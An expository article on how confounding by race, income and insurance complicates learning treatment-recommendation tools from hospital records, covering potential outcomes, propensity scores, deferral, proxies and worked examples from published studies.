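# Race, Income and Insurance as Confounders in Clinical Treatment-Recommendation Tools

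## How treatment advice is learned from patient records

A treatment-recommendation tool is software that uses facts about a patient to suggest which of the available treatments would probably serve that patient best. Some tools encode guidelines that clinicians wrote. Others learn from hospital records of which treatment each past patient received and how that patient fared afterwards.

Suppose a hospital trains a tool on its own records to help doctors choose between two blood-pressure drugs. To get a recommendation, a doctor must enter the patient's age, blood pressure, kidney function and insurance status. The doctor objects that two patients with the same disease should get the same drug, regardless of insurance. The tool's statistician replies that insurance influenced both which drug past patients got and how well they did, so leaving it out of the analysis would mix the effect of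 insurance into the estimated effect of the drug. Both have a point, but the simplest way of building the tool cannot satisfy them both.

Tools similar to this imagined one already exist. The American records-software company Epic works with the health systems that use its products to assemble Cosmos, a dataset covering 310 million patients and 2,336 hospitals. A feature that draws on it, Best Care Choices for My Patient, shows doctors how similar patients responded to the treatments they are considering. Epic planned to pilot the feature first for high blood pressure, according to its *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022). Turning those patients' responses into a sound recommendation takes further steps, and the problem with insurance arises in those steps.

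### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

Many clinical models only predict outcomes. A risk score may give the probability that a patient will develop diabetes, which helps a clinic decide whom to watch closely. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe an antidiabetic drug needs to know how the drug would change that patient's risk, which Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) call a "what if" question in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*. A patient at high risk may benefit less from the drug than one at moderate risk, for example if the drug does not work on the high-risk patient's form of the disease. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* (2026), a review, warns against using prognostic models to select treatments.

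Simply adding the drug to the prediction model as another input does not help. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) gives the example of a drug that doctors prescribe only for mild cases. Even if the drug did nothing, patients on it would do better than other patients. A model trained on those records would correctly predict that people on the drug do well, but advice to start everyone on it would be worthless.

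Prediction models are still useful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, objected to a claim that non-causal models may be futile or even harmful. They argued that these models aim to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, not the result of an intervention. Doctors also sometimes want to know more than a treatment's effect. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, describe two patients who would respond equally to an invasive procedure, one of whom has a good chance of recovering without it. A doctor may reasonably advise them differently. But a tool that recommends one drug over another has to estimate the causal effect of each.

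### Potential outcomes

The usual notation gives each patient two outcomes. Y¹ is the outcome the patient would have with the treatment and Y⁰ the outcome without it (or with the alternative drug). Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because only one of them ever happens. The chart of a patient who took the drug contains Y¹, and nobody will ever observe that patient's Y⁰. Individual effects are therefore out of reach, and the realistic target is an average over patients who are alike in recorded ways:

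τ(x) = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x]

Here X is a list of characteristics measured before treatment, x is one particular set of values, and E stands for an average. The quantity τ(x) is the average treatment effect for patients with those values, called the conditional average treatment effect. It depends on which characteristics X includes. If X includes only age, τ(70) averages over all seventy-year-olds, insured and uninsured together. With two hundred characteristics, nearly every patient has a unique set of values, so estimating τ(x) requires using data from patients who are similar but not identical.

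Records can yield τ(x) only under certain conditions. Consistency requires that the recorded outcome be the potential outcome for the treatment the patient received, so the records must be accurate and each treatment must mean the same thing for every patient. One patient's treatment must also not affect another's outcome, as it might with a contagious disease. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding requires that X include every confounder, meaning every factor that affected both which treatment past patients received and how they fared. Overlap requires that every type of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.

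These conditions do their work in a short chain of reasoning. Write T = 1 for treated patients, T = 0 for untreated ones and Y for the recorded outcome. The average recorded outcome among treated patients of type x is E[Y | T = 1, X = x]. By consistency, this is their average Y¹. If there is no unmeasured confounding, treated patients of type x do not differ systematically from untreated patients of type x, so their average Y¹ is also the average Y¹ for everyone of that type. Overlap guarantees that there are such patients to average over. The same argument applies to the untreated, and subtraction gives

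τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

The right-hand side contains only things that hospitals record.

Overlap is the only one of these conditions that analysts can test from the data, as Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025) point out in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*. Unmeasured confounding is the serious worry. A comparison of cognitive behavioural therapy with antidepressants, for example, would probably have to account for income, health literacy and insurance, and *Race, ethnicity, and considerations for data collection and analysis in research studies* (2024) warns that a dataset may lack any of these. Analysts cannot detect the resulting bias from the records alone, because they would need the missing information to do so. Adding more patients does not remove the bias, and Feuerriegel and colleagues note that it can even reverse the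 sign of the estimate, so that a harmful drug looks helpful. Analysts can, however, ask clinicians what influenced their decisions, and then calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

To check overlap, analysts use the propensity score, e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x), which is the probability that a past patient with characteristics x received the treatment. In a trial that assigns patients by coin toss, the score is 50% for everyone. In hospital records, it reflects doctors' habits, and the analyst has to estimate it. A score near 0 or 1 means that doctors almost always made the same choice for patients of that type, which leaves little evidence about the other choice. Unlike in most machine-learning tasks, perfect prediction of who received the treatment is a problem here, because it suggests that the treated and untreated patients were different kinds of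 people.

### From records to a recommendation

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) works through a real case from start to finish. Patients in hospital with acute heart failure receive diuretics to clear excess fluid, and some of them develop kidney injury during the stay. Their doctors can then reduce the dose, which favours the kidneys, or maintain it, which favours the heart, and there is no clear guideline for choosing between the two. The team had data on 2,157 such stays from one university medical centre. The simplest method they used was a two-model estimator, known as a "T-learner".

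1. Fix the moment of decision. Here it is the first blood test showing creatinine, a marker of kidney function, more than 0.3 mg/dl above its level at admission. Nothing recorded later may enter X.
2. Choose the characteristics. Confounders must go in. Factors that affect only the outcome may go in too, since they make the estimates more precise. Factors that affected only the choice of treatment stay out, as does anything the treatment itself changed. The team ended up with about 200 characteristics.
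3. Divide the past patients by what their doctors did: reduced the dose (T = 0), or maintained or raised it (T = 1).
4. Fit a separate prediction model to each group. Call them f₀ and f₁. Each predicts a later creatinine level from X, which the team converted into a percentage of the way back to the level at admission.
5. For a new patient, run both models and subtract: f₁(x) − f₀(x) is the estimate of τ(x). If f₁ gives 40% recovery and f₀ gives 55%, the estimate is minus 15 points and the tool recommends reducing the dose.
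6. Give no recommendation where the evidence is too weak. This is deferral. The team deferred patients with propensity scores outside the range 0.21 to 0.9, which left 461 of the 530 test patients, and in a stricter version also those for whom the plausible range of τ(x) included zero.

Both f₀ and f₁ are ordinary prediction models. Their difference estimates the effect of a treatment only if the conditions above hold and the variables in X are suitably chosen. Because the two models learn separately, their errors may not cancel, particularly when one group is much smaller than the other. A single model with treatment as an input avoids some of that problem, but it may give treatment too little weight and push the estimated effect towards zero.

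The result is a treatment rule, π, which maps a patient's characteristics to a recommended treatment. The most common rule recommends treatment whenever the estimated τ(x) is positive. Analysts compare rules by their value, V(π) = E[Y^π(X)], which is the average outcome if every patient received what the rule recommends. They have to estimate this value because many past patients received something else. One way is to keep only the patients whose actual treatment agrees with the rule and weight each by one over the probability of receiving that treatment. A patient who had a one-in-four chance of receiving their treatment then counts as four patients. "Doubly robust" estimates combine these weights with an outcome model's predictions so that they depend less on either.

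The heart-failure patients recovered an estimated 22.1% of the way under their doctors' actual decisions, using the doubly robust method. They would have recovered 45.8% under a two-model rule that used a penalised linear regression, and 40.9% under one that used boosted decision trees. Reducing the dose for everybody would have given 37.6%, which the team could not distinguish statistically from the results of the individualised rules. The argument for individual advice comes mainly from a second outcome, readmission for heart failure within 30 days, on which reducing everyone's dose did worse than current care and the decision-tree rule did better. All of these estimates depend on the 200 characteristics including the important confounders, and Gutman and colleagues regard a clinical trial of the recommendations as the ultimate test.

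### Why use records when trials exist

Researchers learn treatment rules from patient records, despite the untestable assumption this requires, mainly because randomized trials are usually built to detect an average effect. Trials remove confounding by design, but a treatment rule depends on how the effect varies between subgroups. Doutreligne and colleagues note that recruiting diverse populations for trials is difficult and that trial samples are often too small to show this variation. Gutman and colleagues add that nearly all recent trials in acute heart failure have been inconclusive, possibly because the patients differ so much from one another.

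Trials can still serve as a check on estimates from patient records. Doutreligne and colleagues used intensive-care records to study whether adding albumin, a blood protein, to ordinary intravenous fluids prevents deaths from sepsis. The patients who received albumin were sicker. Of these 3,559 patients, 80.2% needed drugs to support their blood pressure, compared with 41.7% of the 14,862 who did not receive it. As the team adjusted for more confounders, the estimate from the records moved closer to the trials' finding of no average effect on mortality.

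In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) ran a comparable check on a Californian welfare-to-work programme. Four counties each assigned places at random but at different rates, so pooling their data created confounding. In the raw comparison, the programme appeared to raise earnings by $208 a quarter. Adjusting for recorded characteristics reduced the estimate to $141, close to the $146 obtained using the known assignment rates. Agreement on the average effect is encouraging, but it does not confirm the estimates for particular types of patient, which trials have seldom measured.

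### Sensitive variables and protected attributes

Insurance status, income and race are the standard examples of sensitive variables, which are recorded characteristics that many people believe should not shape treatment advice. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) describes such attributes as often considered "legally, socially or ethically inappropriate" for decision making. Protected attributes are a narrower category, limited to those on which anti-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. Race is protected, but income and insurance status often are not, so a tool that gives different advice to uninsured patients may be lawful and still strike doctors and patients as wrong.

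Listing a variable as sensitive does not settle whether medicine should ignore it. Age and sex are commonly listed, but *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* (2023) argues that some listed variables matter too much to diagnosis and treatment to be hidden from clinical decisions, and that developers have to review the list for each application.

### Two demands on the same variable

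The statistician needs X to contain every confounder. If insurance influenced both the prescriptions and the recoveries but is left out of X, treated and untreated patients of the same recorded type are not comparable, and f₁(x) − f₀(x) no longer estimates τ(x). The doctor wants two patients who differ only in insurance to get the same advice. The two-model procedure uses a single list X for both purposes. If X includes insurance, both models take it as an input, and changing that field alone can change the recommendation. If X omits it, the estimates can be wrong for patients of every kind, including the uninsured patients the omission is meant to protect.

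Risk scores avoid most of the problems caused by confounding. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026) explains that any variable that improves the prediction is useful in a prediction model, whatever its causal role. Leaving out income makes a risk score coarser, but the score can still be right on average across the rich and poor patients it groups together. Leaving income out of a treatment comparison is a bigger problem if the treated group had a larger share of rich patients than the untreated group, because part of the difference in outcomes is then due to income.

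The problem also has practical causes. In *Using Propensity Scores to Develop and Evaluate Treatment Rules with Observational Data*, Roth and Simon (2019) consider characteristics that influenced treatment in a study but would not be available elsewhere, such as a prognosis score used at only one hospital. For each variable, they ask separately whether it may have influenced who got treated and whether future clinics will measure it in the same way. An ethical or legal bar on using a variable creates the same difficulty as a missing measurement. Coston and colleagues use the term "runtime confounding" for any case where some confounders are available when a model is trained but missing or barred when it is used.

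Developers need two lists of variables. The adjustment set makes treated and untreated past patients comparable during the analysis, and the decision factors are the variables that the deployed tool may take as inputs. The two lists already differ in some published work. *Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* (2023), a study of antidepressants, adjusts for a deprivation index as a proxy for socioeconomic status but tailors its advice to age, sex, smoking and psychiatric history. In the Californian data, Athey and Wager found that race and gender appeared to be confounders, although the law forbids using them to allocate places. Coston and colleagues observe that developers who are barred from using a variable in decisions commonly drop it from training as well, which can bias the model considerably if the variable was an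 important confounder.

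## Why the analysis must adjust for race, income and insurance

Whether to adjust for a variable depends on how it relates to the treatment and the outcome under study. Insurance may matter a great deal in a comparison between an expensive drug and a cheap one, but hardly at all between two cheap ones, so developers have to assess its role separately for each treatment decision.

### Confounders, effect modifiers, mediators and instruments

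A confounder affects both treatment and outcome. Some confounders are clinical, like kidney function. Doctors avoid some drugs in patients with weak kidneys, and these patients also tend to do worse whatever they take. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) gives a social example involving statins, which lower cholesterol. If socioeconomic status is a confounder and an analysis of health records leaves it out, the estimated effect of statins will be wrong.

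An effect modifier is a factor across whose values the benefit of the treatment differs. Statins might work better at some ages than at others. Age would then be an effect modifier even in a randomized trial, where nothing confounds the comparison. A small model helps to separate the two ideas. Let T be 1 for patients who received a drug and 0 for the rest, and let Z be 1 for insured patients and 0 for uninsured ones:

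average outcome = a + bT + cZ + dTZ

The effect of the drug is b for uninsured patients and b + d for insured ones, and c is the advantage that insured patients have without the drug. Insurance confounds the comparison if c is not zero and the two groups received the drug at different rates. It modifies the effect if d is not zero. *Race, ethnicity, and considerations for data collection and analysis in research studies* makes the same distinction for ethnicity: controlling for ethnicity allows average outcomes to differ between groups, but testing whether the treatment works differently in them requires an interaction term, like dTZ here.

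A mediator is a factor that the treatment changes and that then changes the outcome. A blood-pressure drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, so an analyst who compared only patients with equal blood pressure a month later would remove the benefit being measured. Adjusting for income and insurance can cause the same error if hospitals record them after treatment starts. In the United States, a patient may lose a job, and the insurance that came with it, because of a hard course of chemotherapy. The analyst therefore needs the patient's insurance status at the time of the treatment decision, which may differ from the latest entry in the chart.

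An instrument is a factor that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. The distance from a patient's home to the nearest clinic offering the treatment might be one. Adjusting for an instrument can harm an analysis. Differences in treatment that arise from distance are the most trustworthy in the data because they are unrelated to how ill the patients were, and comparing only patients who live equally far away removes them. Less variation in treatment remains, which makes the estimate less precise, and hidden confounders account for a larger share of it, which increases any existing bias.

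Gutman and colleagues apply these distinctions by asking clinicians whether the treatment could have changed a variable, and whether the variable plausibly affected past treatment decisions and the outcome. They call variables that affect only the outcome "potential effect modifiers". This label is a little loose, because such a variable can raise everyone's chance of recovery by the same amount with and without treatment, without changing how much the treatment helps.

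A developer can rarely justify leaving out insurance data by classifying insurance as an instrument, which would mean that it affects patients' outcomes only by determining which drugs they can afford. Insurance also pays for check-ups, earlier diagnosis and other medicines. Income is rarely a plausible instrument either, because it affects a patient's housing and diet as well as access to the drug.

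### What leaving out insurance does to an estimate

Suppose that 200 patients have the same disease and are similar in every recorded respect, except that half are insured. A drug lowers the chance of recovery from 80% to 75% for the insured and from 50% to 45% for the uninsured. Doctors, unaware of the harm, give the drug to 80% of the insured and 20% of the uninsured.

| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
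|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Uninsured | 20 | 9 (45%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 69 (69%) | 100 | 56 (56%) |

An analyst without insurance data sees only the bottom row, where the harmful drug seems to add 13 points. Comparing patients within each of the other rows gives the correct effect, a loss of 5 points.

The gap between these answers is 18 points. Insured patients make up 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated group, a difference of 60 points. They also recover 30 points more often than uninsured patients, whichever treatment they get. The bias is the product of these two differences (60% of 30 points is 18 points), so it would be zero if either difference were zero. Even with a smaller imbalance, where doctors treated 60% of the insured and 40% of the uninsured, the bias would be 6 points and the drug would still appear slightly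 beneficial.

To get a single figure for the whole population, the analyst averages over the groups. Weisenthal writes this adjustment as

E[Y | do(T = t)] = E[ E[Y | T = t, Z] ]

where do(T = t) means that everyone receives treatment t, and Z contains all the confounders. With the drug, half the population would recover at a rate of 75% and half at 45%, which averages to 60%. Without it, the average of 80% and 50% is 65%. Propensity scores lead to the same place. Each treated uninsured patient had a one-in-five chance of getting the drug and so counts as five patients, while each treated insured patient counts as one and a quarter. The 9 and 60 recoveries then become 45 and 75, or 120 out of 200, which is again 60%.

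The adjusted effect is minus 5 for everyone, so the right advice is to give the drug to nobody. The analysis had to adjust for insurance to reach this advice, but a doctor would not need to enter a patient's insurance to receive it. In the small model, c is 30 and d is zero, and only d can make the best treatment depend on insurance. As long as the analysis may use a confounder, that confounder creates a conflict between the statistician and the doctor only if the treatment's benefit varies with it.

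Two prediction models, one trained on treated patients and the other on untreated patients, will rarely estimate exactly the same advantage for insured patients, even when the true advantage is the same. If the average treatment effect is close to zero, these chance errors could make the recommendation depend on insurance even though the true treatment effect does not.

The cancellation can also mislead developers who inspect their models. SHAP, a common inspection tool, divides a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) points out that a confounder which shifts treated and untreated outcomes equally vanishes when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, SHAP would attribute none of the variation in the drug's effect to insurance. A developer might reasonably conclude that insurance was safe to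 drop, but dropping it would change the estimate from minus 5 to plus 13.

Brockschmidt and colleagues propose a way to measure the bias from adjusting for only some of the recorded patient characteristics. They take the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients who match on the shortened list, then subtract the average treatment effect for the same patients after full adjustment. When insurance is omitted, the bias is 13 − (−5) = 18. They then divide the bias among the omitted variables. They assume that adjusting for every recorded characteristic is sufficient, so the measure cannot detect a confounder that nobody recorded. It can also be zero when the biases from two omitted confounders cancel.

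Hospitals that lack insurance data may have a proxy, meaning a variable correlated with the missing one. Gutman and colleagues accept a good proxy where the confounder itself is missing. Suppose that the proxy in the example is neighbourhood, and that 80% of the insured patients, but only 20% of the uninsured, live in the richer of two neighbourhoods. Neighbourhood then matches insurance status for four in five patients, but comparing patients within neighbourhoods removes less than a third of the bias, reducing the drug's apparent benefit from 13 points to about 8. Most of the original imbalance in insurance remains. In the richer neighbourhood, 94% of treated patients are insured, compared with 50% of untreated patients.

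### Race as a causal variable

Calling race a confounder seems to imply that it affected both what doctors prescribed and how patients fared. The statistician Paul Holland argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that attributes like race cannot be causes because nobody can assign them, a view summed up in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Part of the worry is that "if a Black patient had been white" could describe several different comparisons, depending on whether that patient would still have had the same parents, grown up in the same street and gone to the same school.

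In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables* (2014), Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson imagined an intervention on something policy could change, rather than on race itself. Under suitable assumptions, the racial gap in health that remains after adjusting for childhood socioeconomic status is the gap that would persist if the groups had the same distribution of that status. In a reply published the same year, *Race and Sex Are Causes*, Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour rejected the premise that a cause must be something people can manipulate. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), treated race as a composite of elements such as skin colour, neighbourhood and social status, some of which researchers can vary. For example, an experimenter can change the name on a job application.

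Developers of a treatment tool can largely avoid the question of whether race is itself a cause, because they are estimating the effect of a drug, which doctors can assign. Adjustment requires only that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics be comparable. Including race can help achieve this even if race is only a marker for what actually influenced prescriptions and recoveries, such as discrimination or the quality of the local clinic.

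The debate helps explain why researchers disagree about adjusting for insurance. Insurance may be a mediator between race and health, because discrimination in employment can leave people uninsured and being uninsured can worsen their health. It may also confound the relationship between a drug and health. A researcher measuring the full racial gap in recovery should not adjust for insurance, because that would hide part of the gap, but not adjusting for it could be a serious mistake for a researcher measuring the drug's effect.

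*Race, ethnicity, and considerations for data collection and analysis in research studies* recommends asking what race represents before including it in a propensity model. If race is a proxy for insurance, income or neighbourhood deprivation, analysts should use those variables instead. They have reason to include race if it captures something else relevant to the outcome, or if they suspect that confounding remains. That seems right, but few hospitals record income well, so analysts will often have to keep race in the model. The neighbourhood example suggests, however, that race alone would be a poor substitute for insurance.

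Even when adjusting for race is justified, a study may have too few participants in some groups to do it. The same article describes a study, based on a real one, with 88 participants, of whom 78 identified as White, four as Asian, one as Black and five as multiple races. Separate categories would give unstable estimates. Merging the other ten participants into one group would assume that they had similar depression scores, and there was no scientific reason to assume this. The article advises against adjusting for race in that case.

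### Race and COVID-19 prescriptions

How much race adds to an adjustment set depends on the other variables in it. Bromley-Dulfano and Barnett (2025), in *Racial Inequities and Access to COVID-19 Treatment*, studied 201,964 patients of a large New England health system who tested positive for COVID-19 between January 2022 and January 2024. They counted how many had a prescription order for either of two antiviral drugs within seven days. The federal government had made the drugs free to patients, yet 31.7% of White patients had an order, compared with 21.0% of Black patients and 21.9% of Latino patients. The researchers then added groups of variables to a regression one after another and recorded the remaining gap.

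| Variables added at each step | Black patients compared with White (points) | Latino patients compared with White (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.8 | −9.8 |
| Age, sex, other illnesses, reasons to avoid the drug | −5.5 | −2.1 |
| Insurance, vaccination, language | −5.3 | −1.1 |
| Date of the visit | −3.3 | +0.7 |
| Type of visit (office, telehealth, online message) | −3.0 | +1.1 |
| Type of COVID-19 test | −2.6 | +1.5 |
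| Clinic | −0.6 | +0.8 |

For Black patients, the final gap was too small to distinguish from zero. If a developer had only the clinical variables, race would still help considerably to predict who received the drugs, and the developer would have to consider it as a possible confounder. With all the variables in the table, race would add very little, at least on average, and the developer could probably leave it out. Whether race was a confounder also depends on how it related to recovery, which the study did not examine.

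The size of each step depends on the order in which the variables were added, so it does not measure their importance. Test type, visit type and clinic were added last and together account for only 2.7 of the 10.8 points, or 25%. Bromley-Dulfano and Barnett also used the Gelbach decomposition, which calculates the share of each group of variables from the final model and so does not depend on the order. By that method, the same three variables account for 53% of the gap, and test type's share rises from 4% to 21%.

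A gap of nearly zero after adjustment also doesn't mean that patients had equal access. The quarter of clinics with the largest share of Black and Latino patients prescribed the drugs 8.2 points less often than the quarter with the smallest. Adjusting for the clinic removes this difference from the comparison, even though it still affected patients. Separately, adjusting for test type could bias an estimate of the drugs' effect from these records. The researchers note that doctors may have been more likely to document a positive home test if they had already decided to prescribe, in which case the treatment decision affected the recorded test type.

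### Two tools built from patient records

Published tools vary in how they choose their variables. An early example, *Machine Learning–Guided Adjuvant Treatment of Head and Neck Cancer* (Howard, Kochanny and colleagues, 2020), studied patients who had surgery followed by radiotherapy, either alone or with chemotherapy. The study excluded patients with the clearest reasons for chemotherapy, which were tumour at the edge of the removed tissue or spread beyond a lymph node. Guidelines listed both options for the remaining patients, and 44% of them received chemotherapy.

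Howard and colleagues took data on 33,526 patients from an American cancer registry and trained three survival models on 80% of them. They ran each model for the same patient with and without chemotherapy, and recommended the option with the longer predicted survival. In the remaining 20%, they compared patients whose treatment matched the recommendation with those whose treatment did not. After weighting by propensity scores, following DeepSurv's recommendations was associated with a 24% lower death rate, compared with 20% for a second neural network and 4% for a random survival forest. The 4% difference was not statistically significant. All three models ranked patients by survival about equally well, and the forest was nominally the best, which illustrates that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of treatment advice.

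The inputs included race, sex, life expectancy, other illnesses and many features of the tumour, but not income or insurance. Howard and colleagues selected variables that predicted survival, which is sensible for a prognostic model but can miss a confounder that had a modest effect on survival and a large effect on treatment. In their discussion of limitations, they note that the registry lacked smoking history and one feature of the tumour, and they treat this as a loss of predictive accuracy. They do not mention race, income or insurance there.

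The data show signs of strong selection. Patients who received chemotherapy had more cancer in their lymph nodes, yet their median survival was 111 months, compared with 97 for the others. They were also younger, and the share over 70 was half as large. The models could adjust for age, but they had no direct way to adjust for how well off patients were. If better-off patients were more likely both to receive chemotherapy and to live long for other reasons, the models would have exaggerated the benefit of chemotherapy, as the analysis without insurance did in the example. The weighted comparison would not have exposed the mistake, because weights correct only for recorded characteristics.

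Adjusting for race may have done little to reduce confounding here, because about 44% of both Black and White patients received chemotherapy. This is not conclusive, since equal overall rates can hide differences between patients at the same stage of disease. Still, the tool may well have used a sensitive variable that the adjustment hardly needed, without two others that were necessary. It also used the radiation dose and the time patients took to complete treatment. Nobody knows these when choosing a treatment, and the choice can affect both, so by the questions that Gutman and colleagues ask, the tool should have excluded them.

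Gutman and colleagues were far more deliberate about confounding in their own tool, which advises on diuretic doses for heart-failure patients who develop kidney injury. Over several months they talked with the clinical team and watched them treat patients. The hospital's records contained every factor the clinicians said influenced their decisions. The researchers argue that people weigh only a limited number of factors, which reduces the scope for hidden confounders, although they add that unconscious influences count too.

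That caveat is especially important for sensitive variables. A doctor can easily explain that a high potassium level affected a prescription, but may not know, or may not want to say, that a patient's poverty did. The tool uses roughly 200 characteristics, including age, sex, earlier admissions, medicines and many laboratory results, but not race, income or insurance. Omitting insurance may be harmless, since the team's clinicians work in Israel, which insures all its residents. Income could still matter if poorer patients arrive sicker in ways that the laboratory results don't show, or return to homes where they recover less well.

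For individual patients, the treatment effects estimated by the tool's two best versions had a correlation of only 0.22. According to the team's own guidance, such low agreement between models may indicate unmeasured confounding. The stricter version's rule for deferring patients allowed for unmeasured confounding, but only enough to shift the odds of treatment by about 10%. In the worked example, knowing a patient's insurance status changes those odds fourfold.

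The group whose dose doctors did not reduce also mixes patients on an unchanged dose with patients on a higher one, although these are different treatments. Some patients may have died before they could be readmitted, which would distort the readmission results. The data are old, from 2004 to 2015.

Gutman and colleagues expect to connect the tool to the hospital's records for a clinical trial, because it needs the full set of patient characteristics to make each recommendation. If they found that income was a confounder and added it, the live tool would need each new patient's income too. They do not consider estimating treatment effects with one set of variables and making recommendations with a smaller set.

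### When doctors almost never treated the uninsured

Adjustment compares treated and untreated patients within each group, so each group must contain enough of both. Suppose doctors in the example had given the drug to only 2 of the 100 uninsured patients. The recovery rate among those two can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. About half of the untreated uninsured patients recover, so the estimated effect will be close to minus 50, zero or plus 50 percentage points, when the true effect is minus 5. This problem is called a failure of overlap, and collecting data on more insured patients will not fix it.

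Leaving insurance out would hide this failure. Of 200 similar patients, 82 would have received the drug, which looks like ample overlap. But 98% of the treated patients would be insured, and the drug would now seem to add 19 points. The tool would recommend it to uninsured patients based almost entirely on data from insured patients.

With insurance in the analysis, the propensity score for uninsured patients is 0.02, and a cautious tool defers, giving no recommendation. Gutman and colleagues used limits of 0.21 and 0.9, which suited their data and are not a general standard, but limits like these could easily make a tool defer for one group only. Even in the original example, where 20 uninsured patients received the drug, the score for the uninsured would be 0.20, just below the lower limit, so the tool would defer for all of them and still advise all the insured.

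The COVID-19 records suggest that this can happen in practice. Of the 3,034 patients for whom Bromley-Dulfano and Barnett could identify no insurance, 300 (about 10%) had a prescription order, compared with 26% of the commercially insured. More than half of these 3,034 patients must have had a chance of a prescription below the 21% limit, because if half had been at or above it, the overall rate would have exceeded 10%. A tool trained on these records with the same limits would therefore give most of these patients no advice.

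Gutman and colleagues justify deferral partly by the lack of evidence and partly by arguing that doctors do not need help with patients whom they consistently treat in the same way. The second reason holds when doctors agree on medical grounds, for example that a drug is dangerous for people with liver failure, but not when they withheld the drug because patients could not pay. Those patients may gain the most from a second opinion.

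The usual measure of a tool's success is an average over patients, which can improve considerably even if all the gains go to the insured. For example, Gutman and colleagues calculate the value of a treatment rule with deferral by assuming that deferred patients receive whatever doctors would have given them anyway, and counting the outcomes in the records.

They therefore recommend checking whether vulnerable groups have unusually extreme propensity scores and whether the tool defers them more often. Their own comparison covers only clinical features. Among 1,139 stays in the training data, the tool deferred 31% of stays by patients with earlier admissions and 25% of first admissions, and deferred patients had more variable kidney function. They could not check whether poorer patients were deferred more often because the data contained no measure of poverty.

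An alternative to deferral is to assume that the drug works equally well for both groups, meaning d is zero, and apply the estimate from insured patients to everyone. This gives the correct answer in the example, but the records contain almost no treated uninsured patients, so they can't be used to test the assumption. Doctors would have to treat more uninsured patients, preferably in a trial, to test it.

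## The ways a sensitive variable can influence advice

A developer who has adjusted for insurance in the analysis may still want to keep it from influencing the advice. The simplest approach is to delete the insurance field from the deployed tool, but whether that works depends on how insurance was affecting the advice.

A sensitive variable influences a tool's advice if some patients would have received a different recommendation had the variable taken another value, or had it not affected the records the tool was trained on. The second condition is needed because a tool with no insurance field can still pass on the effects that insurance had on past care. Such an influence may or may not be justified.

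A sensitive variable can influence a tool's advice in four ways. The variable may be an input, or a permitted input may act as a proxy for it. The tool may imitate past treatment that was unequal, or it may be designed to improve an outcome that hospitals or insurers measured unequally. These ways often work together. For example, a tool that imitates unequal treatment can advise insured and uninsured patients differently only if its inputs help to tell them apart.

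### Inputs and stand-ins

If a deployed tool takes insurance as an input, deleting that field stops insurance from directly influencing its advice. The analysis can still use insurance, and should if it is a confounder.

Neighbourhood can be a proxy for insurance, and insurance for income. Deleting the sensitive variable does not stop it from influencing advice through a proxy and may strengthen that influence, because a model retrained without insurance will tend to give more weight to neighbourhood.

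Arrival by ambulance is a less obvious stand-in for race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) reports that White emergency patients at a Boston hospital were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to have come by ambulance. Zhang also asked a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to assign urgency levels to 220 emergency visits, with and without an added sentence about one of 32 possible stand-ins. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, which would favour White patients on average. However, the sentence about the ambulance also mentioned a delay in finding transport, which may have changed the rating instead. Arrival by ambulance probably also indicates something about how ill a patient is, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to remove it from a tool's inputs.

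Developers cannot check clinical notes field by field, as they can a form, and notes can reveal a patient's race even when they don't state it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed the words that stated a patient's race from nurses' notes on about 58,000 patients at two American hospitals. Models could still distinguish Black patients from White patients, with an AUC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. (The AUC is the chance that a model correctly ranks a random pair of patients, one from each group, so guessing scores 0.5.) Some of the clues were illnesses, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others may reflect what nurses noticed. For example, mentions of bruising and redness predicted that a patient was White, although there is no clinical reason for these signs to be rarer in Black patients.

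Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUC at the first hospital only to 0.73. Forty-two doctors who read some of the same notes guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, so a doctor supervising a tool of this kind would probably not notice that it was relying on race. Summarising the notes automatically does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), race was still predictable from summaries written by language models, even though the summaries rarely mentioned it.

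Medical images also contain such clues. *Reading Race* (2021) showed that models can recognise race in chest X-rays, mammograms and CT scans, including scans from datasets not used in training. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) predicted insurance type from X-rays that showed no disease, with an AUC of about 0.70 in one dataset and 0.68 in another. It isn't clear what their models were detecting. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) had also reported an AUC of 0.70 for predicting insurance type, and suggested that the model might be using age because it focused on bone edges and joints. Chen and colleagues think that age, race and sex are unlikely to explain their result, and suggest that the images may contain traces of differences in equipment or care.

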